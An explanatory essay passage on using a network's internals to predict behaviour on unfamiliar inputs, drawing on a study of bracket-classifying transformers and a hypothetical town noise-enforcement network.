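Internals may be more useful for predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string had either properly nested brackets, as in "(())", or unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by counting.

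All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings such as "))((", with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Some models had learned to count and accepted nearly all of these strings, while others had learned nesting and rejected most. A small group classified them by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not rely on for familiar strings.

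Both bracket rules are exact, so nothing in the experiment was borderline. But the same thing could happen with the noise rule. Suppose louder music always has more bass in the training recordings. One network could learn to measure the sound level and another the bass, and both would get every training case right. They would disagree about a quiet track with heavy bass, which might be a clear case that happened to be missing from the training data.

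Li and colleagues used a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it had learned. Attention heads are components of a transformer that weight parts of the input differently. In some models, certain heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other models turned English statements into questions.

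The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help to carry it out. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, models with one type of predictive head got worse at applying the rule to unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads implement it. Models with another type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so a test on those strings alone would have suggested that the heads hardly matter.

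A reliable correlation is enough if the town only wants to predict how the network will treat music with heavy bass. But if a bar owner asks why the network flagged her music, the town needs to know the cause, because a pattern that merely accompanies the network's rule could give her a false explanation. Reading the internals helps most with recordings that nobody has thought to test, since an engineer can run the network on any doubtful recording she can already describe.

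In the bracket study, the researchers also knew the candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models, whereas she has one network and may not know what else it could have learned. They expect the analysis to be harder for larger models, in which individual attention heads matter less.

If she finds the cause, it can change what people think of the line. She might discover that the network lowers its line when it detects a hip-hop rhythm, which would refute the town's claim that it judges music only by volume. The weights would not show whether anyone noticed this before the first fines went out.
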